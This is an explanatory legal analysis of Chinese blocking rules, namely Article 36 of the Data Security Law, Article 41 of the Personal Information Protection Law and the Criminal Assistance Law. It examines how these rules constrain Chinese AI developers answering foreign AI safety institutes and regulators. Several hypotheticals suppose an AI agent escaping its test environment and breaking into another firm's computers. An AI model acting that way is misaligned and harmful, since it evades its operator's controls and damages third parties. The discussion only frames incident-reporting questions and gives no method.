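# Chinese blocking rules on providing data to foreign authorities and requests from foreign AI safety institutes

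## The Chinese rules and the foreign institutes that test AI

Chinese law forbids companies and individuals in China from giving data or evidence to foreign courts and law enforcement agencies without a Chinese authority's approval. Three statutes contain such a ban: the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of 2018, and the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021. Lawyers know them mainly from lawsuits, corporate investigations and criminal cases.

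Since late 2023, foreign AI safety institutes have also wanted information from technology companies. These government-backed bodies test advanced AI models and study their risks. Some of the models they want to study come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, and an institute that wants to know more about a model than its public release reveals has to ask the developer. None of the three laws mentions these institutes, so a developer that wants to answer must first work out whether it needs permission.

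### What a blocking rule is

A blocking rule is a law that forbids people or companies from complying with a foreign authority's demand unless their own state allows it. The best-known example is a French statute of July 1968, which bars anyone from providing economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence in foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, except where treaties or other laws allow it.

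Blocking statutes are usually justified as protecting a state's sovereignty over evidence. Under mutual legal assistance treaties, one state asks another for documents or witnesses. The state that receives the request can filter what it hands over, and can refuse if its sovereignty is at stake. When a foreign prosecutor writes directly to a company, the company's home state has no chance to do either. The law firm Gibson Dunn's slides, *Navigating Blocking Statutes in Government Investigations* (2026), describe the French statute's purpose as stopping people from bypassing the treaties.

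Resentment of the reach of US law has done at least as much to spread blocking laws. According to Zhou (2023), *Coping with Anti-Investigative Law in Global Corporate Enforcement*, states began passing them in the 1950s, usually after a US investigation had angered them, and about fifteen states had one by 1986. Chinese lawyers describe their own country's rules similarly. Deng and Dai, in *China's Restriction Regulation on Submitting Local Data to Foreign Courts*, call the Data Security Law a "blocking statute" that counteracts "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the power that one country's courts and agencies claim over companies in another.

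Privacy is the third reason, and it makes the label "blocking statute" less clear-cut. Zhou distinguishes blocking statutes, which are meant to obstruct foreign proceedings, from laws that protect something narrower, such as bank secrecy or personal data, and hinder investigators only incidentally. Zhou puts both Chinese data laws in the second group. The distinction matters because American judges have mostly disregarded blocking statutes but deferred more to the narrower laws. *Foreign Data Protection Laws*, a commentary on US litigation, argues that courts should give data protection laws more weight.

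The definition above covers both kinds, since either way the company may not comply without permission. Privacy only partly explains the Chinese rules. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company needs state approval to give personal data to a foreign law enforcement body, even if the person whose data it is consents. This provision looks more like a way to control evidence than to protect privacy, whatever the purpose of the rest of the statute.

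A more critical view of all such laws is that they give companies an excuse to withhold data. Zhou warns that a state can use data restrictions to shield its own firms from foreign oversight while holding back its own enforcement. An AI developer that wanted to hide an embarrassing failure could likewise cite a blocking rule, whether or not the rule applied.

### The three laws, and a newer decree

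The International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law (the Criminal Assistance Law) is the oldest of the three. The standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted it on 26 October 2018 by 171 votes to 1, and it took effect the same day. The Ministry of Justice was the main drafter, according to the legislative record in NPC Observer's *International Criminal Justice Assistance Law of the People’s Republic of China*. The law governs how China and other states help each other in criminal cases. Article 4 bars people and organisations in China from giving evidence or assistance to foreign criminal proceedings without approval.

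China passed the Data Security Law on 10 June 2021, and it came into force on 1 September 2021. It covers the handling and protection of data, personal or not. Article 36 of the National People's Congress' English text, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, forbids organisations and individuals in China from providing data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without approval from the "competent authorities". These are the Chinese government bodies with the power to approve a given disclosure.

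The legislature adopted the Personal Information Protection Law, China's main privacy statute, on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November 2021. Most of the law concerns what companies owe to the people whose information they hold. Article 41 (the "Article 41 ban") applies the rule in Article 36 of the Data Security Law to personal information, in almost the same words, and binds anyone who processes that information.

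A fourth instrument, Decree 835, lets the Ministry of Justice block particular foreign measures. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued these regulations on countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states on 7 April 2026. Once the ministry publishes a notice that a foreign measure is improper, nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so. *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026) describes such a notice from 15 May 2026. The European Commission was investigating Nuctech, a Chinese maker of threat-detection systems, over foreign subsidies, and had asked Nuctech's European companies for employees' emails stored on the parent company's servers in China. The ministry's notice forbade compliance. Although the request was addressed to companies in Europe and concerned their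 own staff, the Chinese rule still blocked it because the servers were in China. A Chinese AI developer with an office in London or Paris could find itself in the same position.

### The institutes

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) defines AI safety institutes broadly, as government-backed organisations with a responsibility for reducing AI risks. Some concentrate on bias, privacy violations or harmful content, while the British and American ones test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

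Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. It was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries. They also point out that the British institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

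The American body is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was recently renamed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but many documents still use its former name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates their models for national security risks. Its remit also includes assessing the systems of "adversary" countries, including for backdoors and other covert behaviour. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reported that officials had recently asked the centre to answer informally to a White House office.

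Those last details affect how Chinese officials would view a request from Washington. The centre has already assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An official deciding whether a Chinese company may send it internal records would be dealing with a body that looks for technical risks and also studies rival countries' AI for the US government. Officials might be more receptive to the British institute's requests, though this is a guess about politics, not law.

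Unlike the other bodies, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate the models itself, and the Commission can impose fines. Japan, South Korea and Singapore each have an AI Safety Institute. Several of these bodies cooperate through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

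China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 around the time of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its Chinese name translates more literally as a research "network", and it links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* quotes its description of itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign AI security institutes. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA did not itself test frontier models and that its exact relationship to the government was unclear.

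The member institutions do the testing. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, singles out two of them for evaluations. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that runs the Fangsheng testing platform. The other is the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. A foreign institute seeking a Chinese technical partner would probably start with these two. CnAISDA can make introductions, but nothing in its published role suggests that it can approve a disclosure under any of the three laws.

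### What an institute might ask for

Foreign institutes can do much of their testing without requesting data from Chinese developers. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, so anyone can download their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The British AI Security Institute tested both models' ability in cyber operations and found them about as capable as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

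An institute can download a model only after its release, when any dangerous capability is already in public hands, and the download does not include the developer's own test results or its record of what went wrong. Under agreements that NIST announced in May 2026, American developers already let the US centre evaluate models before release. An institute that wanted comparable cooperation from a Chinese developer might ask for any of the following.

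| Request | What the developer would hand over | Personal information? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | A copy of the weights, or access to the model on the developer's servers | Usually not in any obvious form, though a model can memorise names and details from its training data |
| Evaluation results | Scores, test questions, the model's answers | Usually not, unless the tests use real people's data |
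| Incident records | Logs, internal reports and analysis of a failure or dangerous behaviour | Often: account details, users' messages, names of staff |
| User conversations | Prompts and replies, perhaps a sample that shows misuse | Almost always |
| Training-data descriptions | Sources, amounts, filtering methods | Rarely in a summary, often in raw samples |
| Interviews with staff | Spoken or written answers from engineers and managers | Yes, at least about the people who speak |

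The right-hand column matters because the Article 36 ban covers data of any kind, while the Article 41 ban also applies if the data includes personal information. Removing names from a set of user conversations may avoid the Article 41 ban, but it doesn't affect the Article 36 ban.

Incident records are likely to be the most awkward item. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, indicates what they might cover. It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents (systems that act by themselves toward a goal) take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the limits their operator has set. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The guidance advises developers to collect and keep evidence of such events, and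 to notify the government.

Suppose an agent at a Chinese company breaks out of its test environment and gets into another firm's computers. The log showing how it happened may also contain employees' account names, the other firm's data and a description of an unfixed security hole. An institute would want the log because of that detail. Japan AISI assumes that incidents are inevitable, and its framework for responding to them covers whether an operator can observe and contain what its system does, which an outsider could hardly check without logs.

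Requests for the same documents can have different purposes. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange meant to help developers, researchers and governments all learn, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority. A Chinese developer that describes a failure at a technical meeting is sharing information. Reporting the same failure to a regulator that could fine the developer is much closer to what blocking rules were written to control.

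Requests can also be voluntary or compulsory. A developer may refuse a voluntary request without legal penalty in the requesting country, while refusing a compulsory one can lead to fines, court orders or loss of market access. The British institute can make only voluntary requests, but the AI Office can make both kinds.

The two data laws contain no general exemption for voluntary requests. Their bans depend on where the data is stored and who receives it. For data stored in mainland China, the first question is therefore whether the institute is a "judicial or law enforcement body". This would be easier to answer under French law, because part of the 1968 statute covers sensitive information given to "foreign public authorities" in general, which surely include a government testing institute. The Chinese wording is narrower and may not cover an institute.

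If the wording covers the institute, the developer needs approval from the "competent authorities," but neither Article 36 nor Article 41 specifies which office that is.

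## What the two data laws forbid

A developer needs to find the competent authority only if one of the two bans covers what it wants to hand over. Each ban is a single sentence. The first sentence of Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires the competent authorities to handle foreign requests for data under Chinese law and treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The second sentence is the ban, which applies only if the provider, the place of storage and the recipient all fit its wording and the competent authority has not approved the disclosure. If any of these conditions is not met, Article 36 does not prevent the disclosure, though another Chinese rule might. The ban in Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law works the same way but applies to a slightly different group.

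Whether an AI safety institute counts as a law enforcement body is a separate, difficult question. The other conditions are easier to follow with a recipient that clearly counts, so the example for now is a foreign regulator that can fine companies and wants a Chinese developer's records.

Only the Chinese version of the statute, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国数据安全法* (2021), has legal force, and English versions differ from it in small ways. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) is careful and well annotated, but in the article on penalties it mistakenly has regulators "order corrections" after a breach of Article 36 instead of issuing a warning.

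### Who must obey

The Article 36 ban binds organisations and individuals "within the territory" (境内) regardless of nationality, so it covers an American company's Beijing office as much as a Chinese start-up. It also covers employees personally. An engineer in Hangzhou who emails a log to a foreign regulator without telling anyone has broken the law, whatever the company's policy.

The drafts of the law did not specify where the provider had to be. In *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?*, an analysis from the Chinese firm Global Law Office, Zhou, Li and Chen (2021) suggest that legislators limited the rule to providers in China because they saw how hard it would be to punish organisations elsewhere.

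Article 41 applies to personal information "handlers" ("processors" in some translations), which the Personal Information Protection Law defines as organisations or individuals that decide for themselves why and how to process personal information. An AI company is the handler of its users' conversations, but a cloud provider that only stores them on the company's instructions usually isn't. In that case, only the Article 36 ban would stop a Chinese cloud provider from giving the conversations to a foreign regulator.

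In another respect, Article 41 is the wider of the two, because it does not require the handler to be in China. Parts of the Personal Information Protection Law apply to companies abroad that serve people in China or analyse their behaviour. A Singapore company that runs a chatbot for mainland users could therefore come directly under the Article 41 ban for any of their personal information it stores in China.

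### What counts as data

Article 3 of the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form. This includes a model's weights, a spreadsheet of test scores, a server log and a printed memo. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data* (2021) notes that the ban does not appear to be limited to "important data" and "core data", which the law restricts further.

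The word "record" excludes information that nobody has recorded, so an engineer who answers a regulator's questions about a failure from memory is arguably not providing data. Reading a log aloud over the phone is different, because the listener gets the contents of a record. Neither law settles whether an engineer who studies the log in the morning and summarises it that afternoon is providing data. A cautious company would treat the summary as data.

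Article 41 covers personal information, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. Because personal information is a kind of data, a handler in China that breaks the Article 41 ban will nearly always break the Article 36 ban too.

### What "stored in China" means

Hong (2021) compares American, European and Chinese rules on law enforcement access to data abroad in *“法律战”旋涡中的执法跨境调取数据*, and traces China's focus on where data is stored to a pre-internet idea of sovereignty that ties data to geographic borders. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US law enforcement can demand communications data from companies under US jurisdiction even when they store it in another country. The US can therefore order a company to hand over a file it controls even when Chinese law bans the company from doing so because the file is stored in China.

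The Article 36 ban covers data stored in China even if it originated abroad. In May 2021 the US-China Business Council (USCBC), which represents American companies, asked the legislature to exempt data that originated abroad and was only processed in China. Its submission, *美中贸易全国委员会对《中华人民共和国数据安全法（草案）》（二次审议稿）的意见* (2021), argued that this would make the law's scope more workable. The final law contains no such exemption. If a user in London has a dangerous conversation with a Chinese chatbot and the developer keeps the transcript in Hangzhou, the ban covers the transcript.

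A server in Hong Kong is most likely outside both bans, though sending mainland data there counts as an export under separate rules. DigiChina translates the Data Security Law's wording as "within the mainland territory", and Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) also leaves Hong Kong and Macau out of its definition of China. National laws apply in Hong Kong only if the national legislature lists them in an annex to the territory's Basic Law, and it has not listed the Data Security Law. WilmerHale's *China's Draft Data Security Law Would Penalize Unauthorized Data Export* (2021) argued, probably wrongly, that that law's ban would extend to data stored in Hong Kong and Macau, because the draft defined its territory without excluding them.

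Neither law sets a minimum period of storage. If a developer runs its systems in Singapore but its staff in Hangzhou save copies of logs on their laptops, the developer has data stored in China, perhaps without realizing it.

### What "provide" means

The two laws do not define "provide" (提供) either. Article 3 lists it as a form of data handling, alongside transmission and public disclosure. Listing public disclosure separately suggests that publishing a safety report online differs from providing it to a regulator, though this is an inference from a list.

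Neither ban is limited to data that leaves the country. A company that lets a foreign official read a log in a meeting room in Hangzhou has "provided" the data in the ordinary sense of the word, just as it would have by emailing the log.

It is less clear whether the ban covers data handed to a private party. Jones Day thought it uncertain whether the ban applied when foreign court rules oblige a Chinese company to give documents to its opponent in a lawsuit, because the opponent will use them before the judge but the company gives nothing to the court directly. A developer that sends incident records to a private auditor abroad could face the same doubt if the auditor later answers to a regulator. But Zhou and colleagues think a Chinese company that provides data without approval is likely to break Article 36 whether it does so directly or through a foreign affiliate.

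### How the drafts grew stricter

The first draft of the Data Security Law, which the legislature published in July 2020, was milder. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) of that draft, the rule was Article 33 and applied when a foreign law enforcement body needed to consult data stored in the mainland. The company had to report the request to the competent department and could hand over the data once it had permission. The draft did not mention foreign courts, and it set no specific penalty for handing over data without permission.

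The second draft, of April 2021, extended the rule to judicial bodies, and so to civil cases in which a judge rather than an agency demands the documents. The draft also introduced fines. According to WilmerHale, these would have been RMB 100,000 to 1 million for a company and RMB 20,000 to 200,000 for the responsible individuals.

Both drafts still applied only when a foreign body needed or required data. A company that volunteered data to a foreign prosecutor in the hope of leniency could have argued that the rule did not apply because nobody had asked for the data. The final text of June 2021 drops this condition and forbids providing the data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that companies now also need approval to volunteer data, even the financial reports they file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

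For an AI developer, this is the most important change made during drafting. Article 36 treats answering a regulator's informal enquiry, complying with a court order and sending an unprompted email about a near-miss the same way, as long as the recipient is a judicial or law enforcement body.

One weak counterargument is that the first sentence of Article 36 still concerns foreign "requests", so the second might only govern how companies respond to them. In the guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, Chen (2025), a partner at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, describes the ban in one place as covering data provided "as requested". But legislators had a text with that limit and removed the limit. A stronger objection to the strict reading is that Chinese companies listed in New York have kept filing their reports since 2021, and no regulator seems to have punished one under Article 36 for doing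 so. Either the authorities read the ban more narrowly than Zhou and colleagues do, or they tolerate routine filings.

### One incident record in four places

Suppose a developer has its head office and main servers in Hangzhou and a subsidiary in Singapore. One of its agents has escaped from a test environment, and the company has written up what happened and kept the logs. A foreign regulator wants this incident record.

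If the record is on a server in Hangzhou and the parent company sends it, the transfer meets every condition of the Article 36 ban. Lawyers agree that the company needs approval. The ban would apply even though the agent did its damage in another country. If the logs name users or staff, the Article 41 ban also applies.

The case is harder if the Singapore subsidiary uses its own login to download the record from Hangzhou and then passes it on. The subsidiary is not in China, so the answer depends on what the parent did. Zhou and colleagues would look at whether the Chinese company had any control over the data, knew about the disclosure and consented to it. If the Chinese company runs the servers, they would naturally assume it was involved, since someone there must have granted the access. If the foreign company runs the servers and acts alone, they consider the risk to the Chinese company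 uncertain.

Now suppose the developer copied the record to Singapore months ago so that engineers there could help fix the fault, and the subsidiary gives the regulator its own copy. On the wording alone, the Article 36 ban does not seem to apply, because the subsidiary and its copy are both outside China. Article 3 supports this reading because it defines data as the record, not the information in it, and the file in Singapore is a separate record from the one in Hangzhou.

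Lawyers were much less sure. Clifford Chance asked whether Article 36 would still apply to data that a company had already moved abroad for other reasons, and found no clear answer. WilmerHale, writing about the second draft, thought routine transfers within a corporate group could give a head office abroad at least some of what it needed to answer a government investigation. But Zhou and colleagues say that if there is any sign at the time of the transfer that a foreign agency will be involved, such as a plan to report the matter to it, the Chinese company still needs approval before the agency gets the data, even though the data has already left China.

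Without that harder line, a company could avoid the ban by sending its data through Singapore first. The timing and purpose of the copy probably decide most cases. A copy made in the ordinary course of work, before anyone expected a regulator to ask for it, is fairly safe under Article 36, but one made after the regulator's letter arrived is not. Incident records are harder to classify, because a company that sends the logs of a dangerous failure abroad can often foresee that some government will want them.

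The developer has a stronger case if it created the record abroad and has only ever kept it there. Zhou and colleagues think the Article 36 ban generally does not cover data that a company generates in China but collects and stores directly on foreign servers. Their example is the whistleblower software that many multinationals use, which sends complaints from employees in China straight to a server abroad. An incident-tracking system hosted in Singapore works similarly. However, the record must be stored only abroad, with no backup in Hangzhou.

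Zhou and colleagues report that some multinationals thought of moving all their servers abroad for this reason as soon as they read Article 36. The law doesn't forbid this outright, but other rules restrict it. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle personal information above a set volume must store what they collect in China on servers there. Separate limits on "important data" and state secrets can also apply wherever the server is.

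Finally, the developer could leave the record in Hangzhou and let the foreign regulator's staff view it remotely, with downloads switched off. No copy would go abroad, but the regulator would still be reading data stored in China. The two laws don't mention remote access, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's data regulator, covers it in its guide to the separate rules on exporting data. The CAC treats data kept in China as exported if people abroad can query, retrieve or download it. Officials who take that view are unlikely to accept that showing a foreign regulator a file is not "providing" it. Switching off downloads may protect trade secrets, but it probably doesn't help the developer under Article 36.

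### Later rules

In 2021, law firms expected implementing rules to settle many of these questions, but five years later the rules have mostly not done so. The statute seems unchanged. NPC Observer, a website that tracks the National People's Congress, still listed the 2021 version as current in August 2025, and a year later Luo (2026), in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*, described regulators as enforcing existing data laws.

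The main addition is the State Council's regulations on network data, the *网络数据安全管理条例*, which implement the two data laws and the Cybersecurity Law. The State Council issued them in September 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025 (Dong, Guo and Chen 2026, *Recent Notable Regulatory Cases Involving Cross-Border Data Transfers*). Regulations rank below statutes in China, so they could not have lifted either ban. They also don't seem to have clarified Article 36 much in practice, since Chen's 2025 guide still explains it by restating the statute and cites no implementing rule that defines its terms.

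The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has gone further within its own sector with its *工业和信息化领域数据安全管理办法（试行）* (2023), which covers industrial, telecommunications and radio data. Mark (2023), in *China MIIT Releases Data Security Management Measures*, dates the measures to December 2022 and says they took effect on 1 January 2023. They probably apply to AI developers. Duan, Cai and Wang (2021), in *正当其时*, a commentary on an earlier draft, read that draft as applying to software and information technology companies of all kinds, and possibly to anyone who runs an app.

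The ministry has also drafted guidance on how severely its officials should punish breaches, including breaches of Article 36. It is the most detailed official indication of the penalties that an unauthorised disclosure might bring.

### The penalties

Article 48 of the Data Security Law sets the penalties for breaking the Article 36 ban. The Personal Information Protection Law has no penalty specific to Article 41, so its general penalty provision, Article 66, applies.

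| Breach | Company | Responsible individuals | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, ordinary | Optional fine of RMB 100,000 to 1 million | Optional fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 | Warning |
| Article 36, serious consequences | RMB 1 million to 5 million | RMB 50,000 to 500,000 | Possible suspension of business or loss of licences |
| Article 41, ordinary | Up to RMB 1 million if the company refuses to correct the breach | RMB 10,000 to 100,000 in the same case | Correction order, warning, confiscation of illegal gains |
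| Article 41, serious | Up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover | RMB 100,000 to 1 million | Possible suspension, loss of licences, and a temporary ban on holding senior posts |

Five million renminbi, about $770,000 in 2021 by Jones Day's conversion, is a small sum for a large AI company, and the possible loss of a business licence matters far more. The fine can be higher if the data includes personal information. When one act breaks two Chinese laws, the authority can impose only one fine, and it applies the law with the higher fine. Providing a log that contains user names could therefore cost a company ten times as much as providing the same log without them, or more if the authority bases the fine on turnover.

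The personal fines may deter people more than the corporate ones do. Article 48 covers the managers directly in charge and others directly responsible, without listing any positions. Zhou and colleagues think this could include IT managers, data protection officers, heads of legal or compliance, and whichever executive made the final decision. At an AI developer, the head of the safety team would be an obvious candidate, since a foreign institute would probably write to that person.

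The Data Security Law doesn't define "serious" consequences, but MIIT's draft guidance, *工业和信息化领域数据安全行政处罚裁量指引（试行）（征求意见稿）*, proposes some thresholds. Consequences are minor if, for example, the breach involves no more than 10 million ordinary records or causes no more than RMB 10 million in direct losses. They are serious if it involves more than 100 million records or causes more than RMB 50 million in losses. If a breach involves important data, its consequences aren't minor, however few the records.

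By those measures, a single incident record would normally be a minor matter. The draft would let officials waive the penalty if a company's first breach did little harm and the company promptly corrected it, or if the company could prove it was not at fault. A company that acted under coercion would get a reduced penalty. This might matter to a developer facing a foreign court order, but the draft does not specify whether such an order counts as coercion.

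The draft sets a heavier penalty for a breach that provokes an adverse public reaction, and news that a Chinese company gave a foreign government information about its AI failures could easily provoke one. The draft also uses "serious consequences" to describe both cases at the top of the ordinary penalty range, with fines of RMB 200,000 to 1 million, and cases in the higher range, which starts at RMB 1 million, so an official could put the same breach in either.

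### The record of enforcement

No Chinese authority appears to have published a penalty under Article 36 or Article 41. A Chinese-language search for penalties against companies that gave data to foreign enforcement bodies found none.

Chinese regulators are enforcing other rules on sending data abroad. Luo lists cross-border transfers of personal information among the regulators' three priorities for 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Update on China Data Privacy Enforcement* (2025) describes a case announced in September 2025, in which the authorities acted against the Shanghai subsidiary of a European luxury brand for illegally transferring personal information. In June 2026 the CAC's Shanghai office fined Ctrip, a large travel agency, RMB 10 million. According to DLA Piper's *China's data regulator means business* (2026), Ctrip had transferred personal data overseas without the required security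 assessments. The fine is well above the RMB 1 million limit for ordinary breaches of the Personal Information Protection Law, so the office must have considered the breach serious. But both cases concerned the general rules on exporting personal information, which apply whoever the recipient is, rather than disclosure to a foreign authority.

The nearest thing to a precedent is an investigation that began in July 2021, before either data law was in force. Jones Day reported that the authorities were investigating a major Chinese technology company over data security, partly because of data it had provided to foreign authorities. The description fits Didi, the ride-hailing company, which had listed in New York a few days before the investigation began. In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi about RMB 8 billion. The violations it published concerned the collection and handling of users' personal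 information. The CAC also referred to conduct that seriously affected national security, but kept the details secret.

That secrecy is one reason not to read too much into the lack of published penalties. If officials regard a disclosure to a foreign government as a national security matter, they may punish it without announcing it or give a private warning instead. Many breaches must also go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues observed in 2021 that the Criminal Assistance Law, which has no penalties of its own, depended in practice on companies coming forward. The two data laws have penalties, but authorities still have to learn of a disclosure before they can impose them. They might learn quickly of a disclosure to an AI safety institute, because institutes publish their evaluations, and a report that quotes a developer's internal logs would show where they came from.

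## Requests made for criminal investigations

A foreign prosecutor's office is clearly a law enforcement body, so the Article 36 ban covers any data stored in China that a developer might give it. The developer must also obey the Criminal Assistance Law, which applies to fewer kinds of case but forbids more kinds of help.

### What the law forbids

Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018, official English text) defines this assistance as help between China and a foreign state in the "inspection, investigation, prosecution, trial, execution and other activities of criminal cases". Examples include serving documents, collecting evidence, arranging for witnesses to testify, and freezing property.

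Article 4 bans giving a foreign state evidence or any of this help without approval. Lawyers cite the ban as the article's third paragraph, though the English text merges it with the second. The same paragraph bars foreigners from conducting criminal proceedings on Chinese territory without approval. An FBI agent therefore may not interview an engineer in Hangzhou about a crime without approval, and the engineer may not agree to such an interview.

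The law is narrower than the two data laws because it covers only criminal cases. *China Enacts New International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law* (Clark, Meyer and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the law presumably doesn't extend to civil inquiries by the US Securities and Exchange Commission or to private lawsuits. The paper also says that the law doesn't restrict the transfer of documents in a purely internal investigation.

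It is wider in other respects. It covers testimony to a foreign prosecutor, even from an engineer who answers from memory and hands over no record. Article 4 also applies regardless of where the evidence is stored, so it covers an employee in Hangzhou who sends a foreign prosecutor incident logs that the developer has kept only in Singapore.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so giving it something probably counts as giving it to a "foreign state" under the Criminal Assistance Law. The institute could not avoid the law by showing that it isn't a law enforcement body, but most of its requests fall outside the law because they have nothing to do with a criminal case.

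The Criminal Assistance Law has no penalties of its own, and the implementing provisions of April 2024 don't add any, according to Liao's *China Issues New Provisions on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun. Liao expects the authorities to use other laws, above all the Data Security Law and its fines for breaking the Article 36 ban. That would work for records stored in China, but it's much less clear how it would work for spoken testimony or the log in Singapore. The Criminal Assistance Law may therefore be hard to enforce where it goes further than the data laws.

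### How an official request works

Suppose attackers use a Chinese developer's model to break into a British hospital's network. The police want the attackers' account details and prompts, which the developer stores in Hangzhou.

Britain and China signed a mutual legal assistance treaty for criminal investigations in December 2013. It took effect on 15 January 2016 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2016). A British minister, or the Lord Advocate in Scottish cases, sends the request to China's Ministry of Justice or Ministry of Public Security. Under the equivalent US agreement of June 2000, the Attorney General writes to China's Ministry of Justice ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America*, 2000). China has similar treaties with more than 60 countries. A country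 without one has to use diplomatic channels and promise to help China in return.

A request for help with a criminal investigation must describe the case, the relevant law, the evidence sought and how that evidence relates to the case, and it normally needs a Chinese translation. The ministry that receives it acts as the "liaison authority" and mainly checks the paperwork. It can ask for corrections, or refuse at once if the request clearly harms China's sovereignty, security or public interest. Otherwise it forwards the request to the competent authority, which decides whether China will help.

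Unlike the data laws, the Criminal Assistance Law names the main bodies that could handle a request: the National Supervisory Commission (the anti-corruption body), the Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate (the top prosecutor's office), the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security. Under the 2024 provisions, officials must choose among them based on each body's legal duties, the nature of the request and the stage of the case. Liao suggests that a case at trial may go to the court and one under investigation to the Ministry of Public Security, which would probably handle the hospital attack.

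If the ministry agrees to help, it assigns the work to an executing body, here most likely the local police. The developer must then cooperate with the Chinese body collecting the evidence, according to CTILS's *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (2025), an article by lawyers at the Chinese firm Jingtian & Gongcheng. The results go back to Britain through the same offices.

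The 2024 provisions were the first to set time limits for every stage:

| Step | Who does it | Ordinary limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check the request and forward it | Liaison authority | 45 days |
| Decide whether to help | Competent authority | 45 days |
| Collect the evidence or report back | Executing body | 90 days |
| Process the results | Competent authority | 45 days |
| Send the results abroad | Liaison authority | 45 days |

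These time limits add up to 270 days, or about nine months. In urgent or high-impact cases, each body has 30 days to handle the request, or 15 if it needs to freeze assets. Major and complicated cases have no fixed limit, and an international cyberattack could easily count as one.

Liao reports that before the provisions, practitioners estimated that a typical case took six months to a year and some took several years. Nine months is within the usual range, so the new limits may do more to prevent very long delays than to speed up ordinary requests.

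The US has had worse results. Justia's *In re: Sealed Case* (2019) summarises a dispute in which the US government demanded records directly from three Chinese banks. A Justice Department official told the court that the US had made 50 requests for bank records under the agreement in the previous decade and received no relevant records for 35 of them. The US considered most of the other 15 responses inadequate or late. China's Ministry of Justice wrote to the court that the agreement worked effectively and that China had helped in many cases. These figures are only a rough guide to how China would treat a request about AI, because they predate the 2024 time limits and because bank records linked to North Korea are politically sensitive.

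### Refusals and limits on use

Under Article 14, China may refuse a request if the conduct isn't a crime in China, if Chinese authorities are already dealing with the same crime or have finished doing so, or if the offence is political or purely military. It may also refuse if the foreign state is pursuing someone because of race, religion, political opinion or similar grounds, or if the evidence has no substantial connection with the case. Article 4 adds harm to China's sovereignty, security or public interest as a general ground. China's treaties with the United States and the United Kingdom contain similar lists.

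The hospital attack would meet the first test, since hacking is a crime in both countries. A foreign prosecution of an AI company for concealing a safety incident might not meet it if Chinese law has no matching offence, but both treaties would still allow China to help.

Security is probably the bigger obstacle. A developer's analysis of an attack may reveal how an advanced model works and where its safeguards fail, and Chinese officials could regard that as a security matter even if they are willing to help catch the hackers. But they can refuse only part of a request or attach conditions. For example, they might hand over the attackers' prompts but withhold the developer's analysis. Under both treaties, they must consider whether conditions would solve the problem before refusing, and must explain any refusal.

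Foreign investigators may use the evidence they receive only for the case named in the request, unless China agrees otherwise. British police would therefore need China's consent to pass the developer's logs to the AI Security Institute for research on the model's weaknesses. Under Article 18 of the Criminal Assistance Law, the competent authority would decide whether to give it. The restriction ends once the evidence has lawfully become public, for example in open court.

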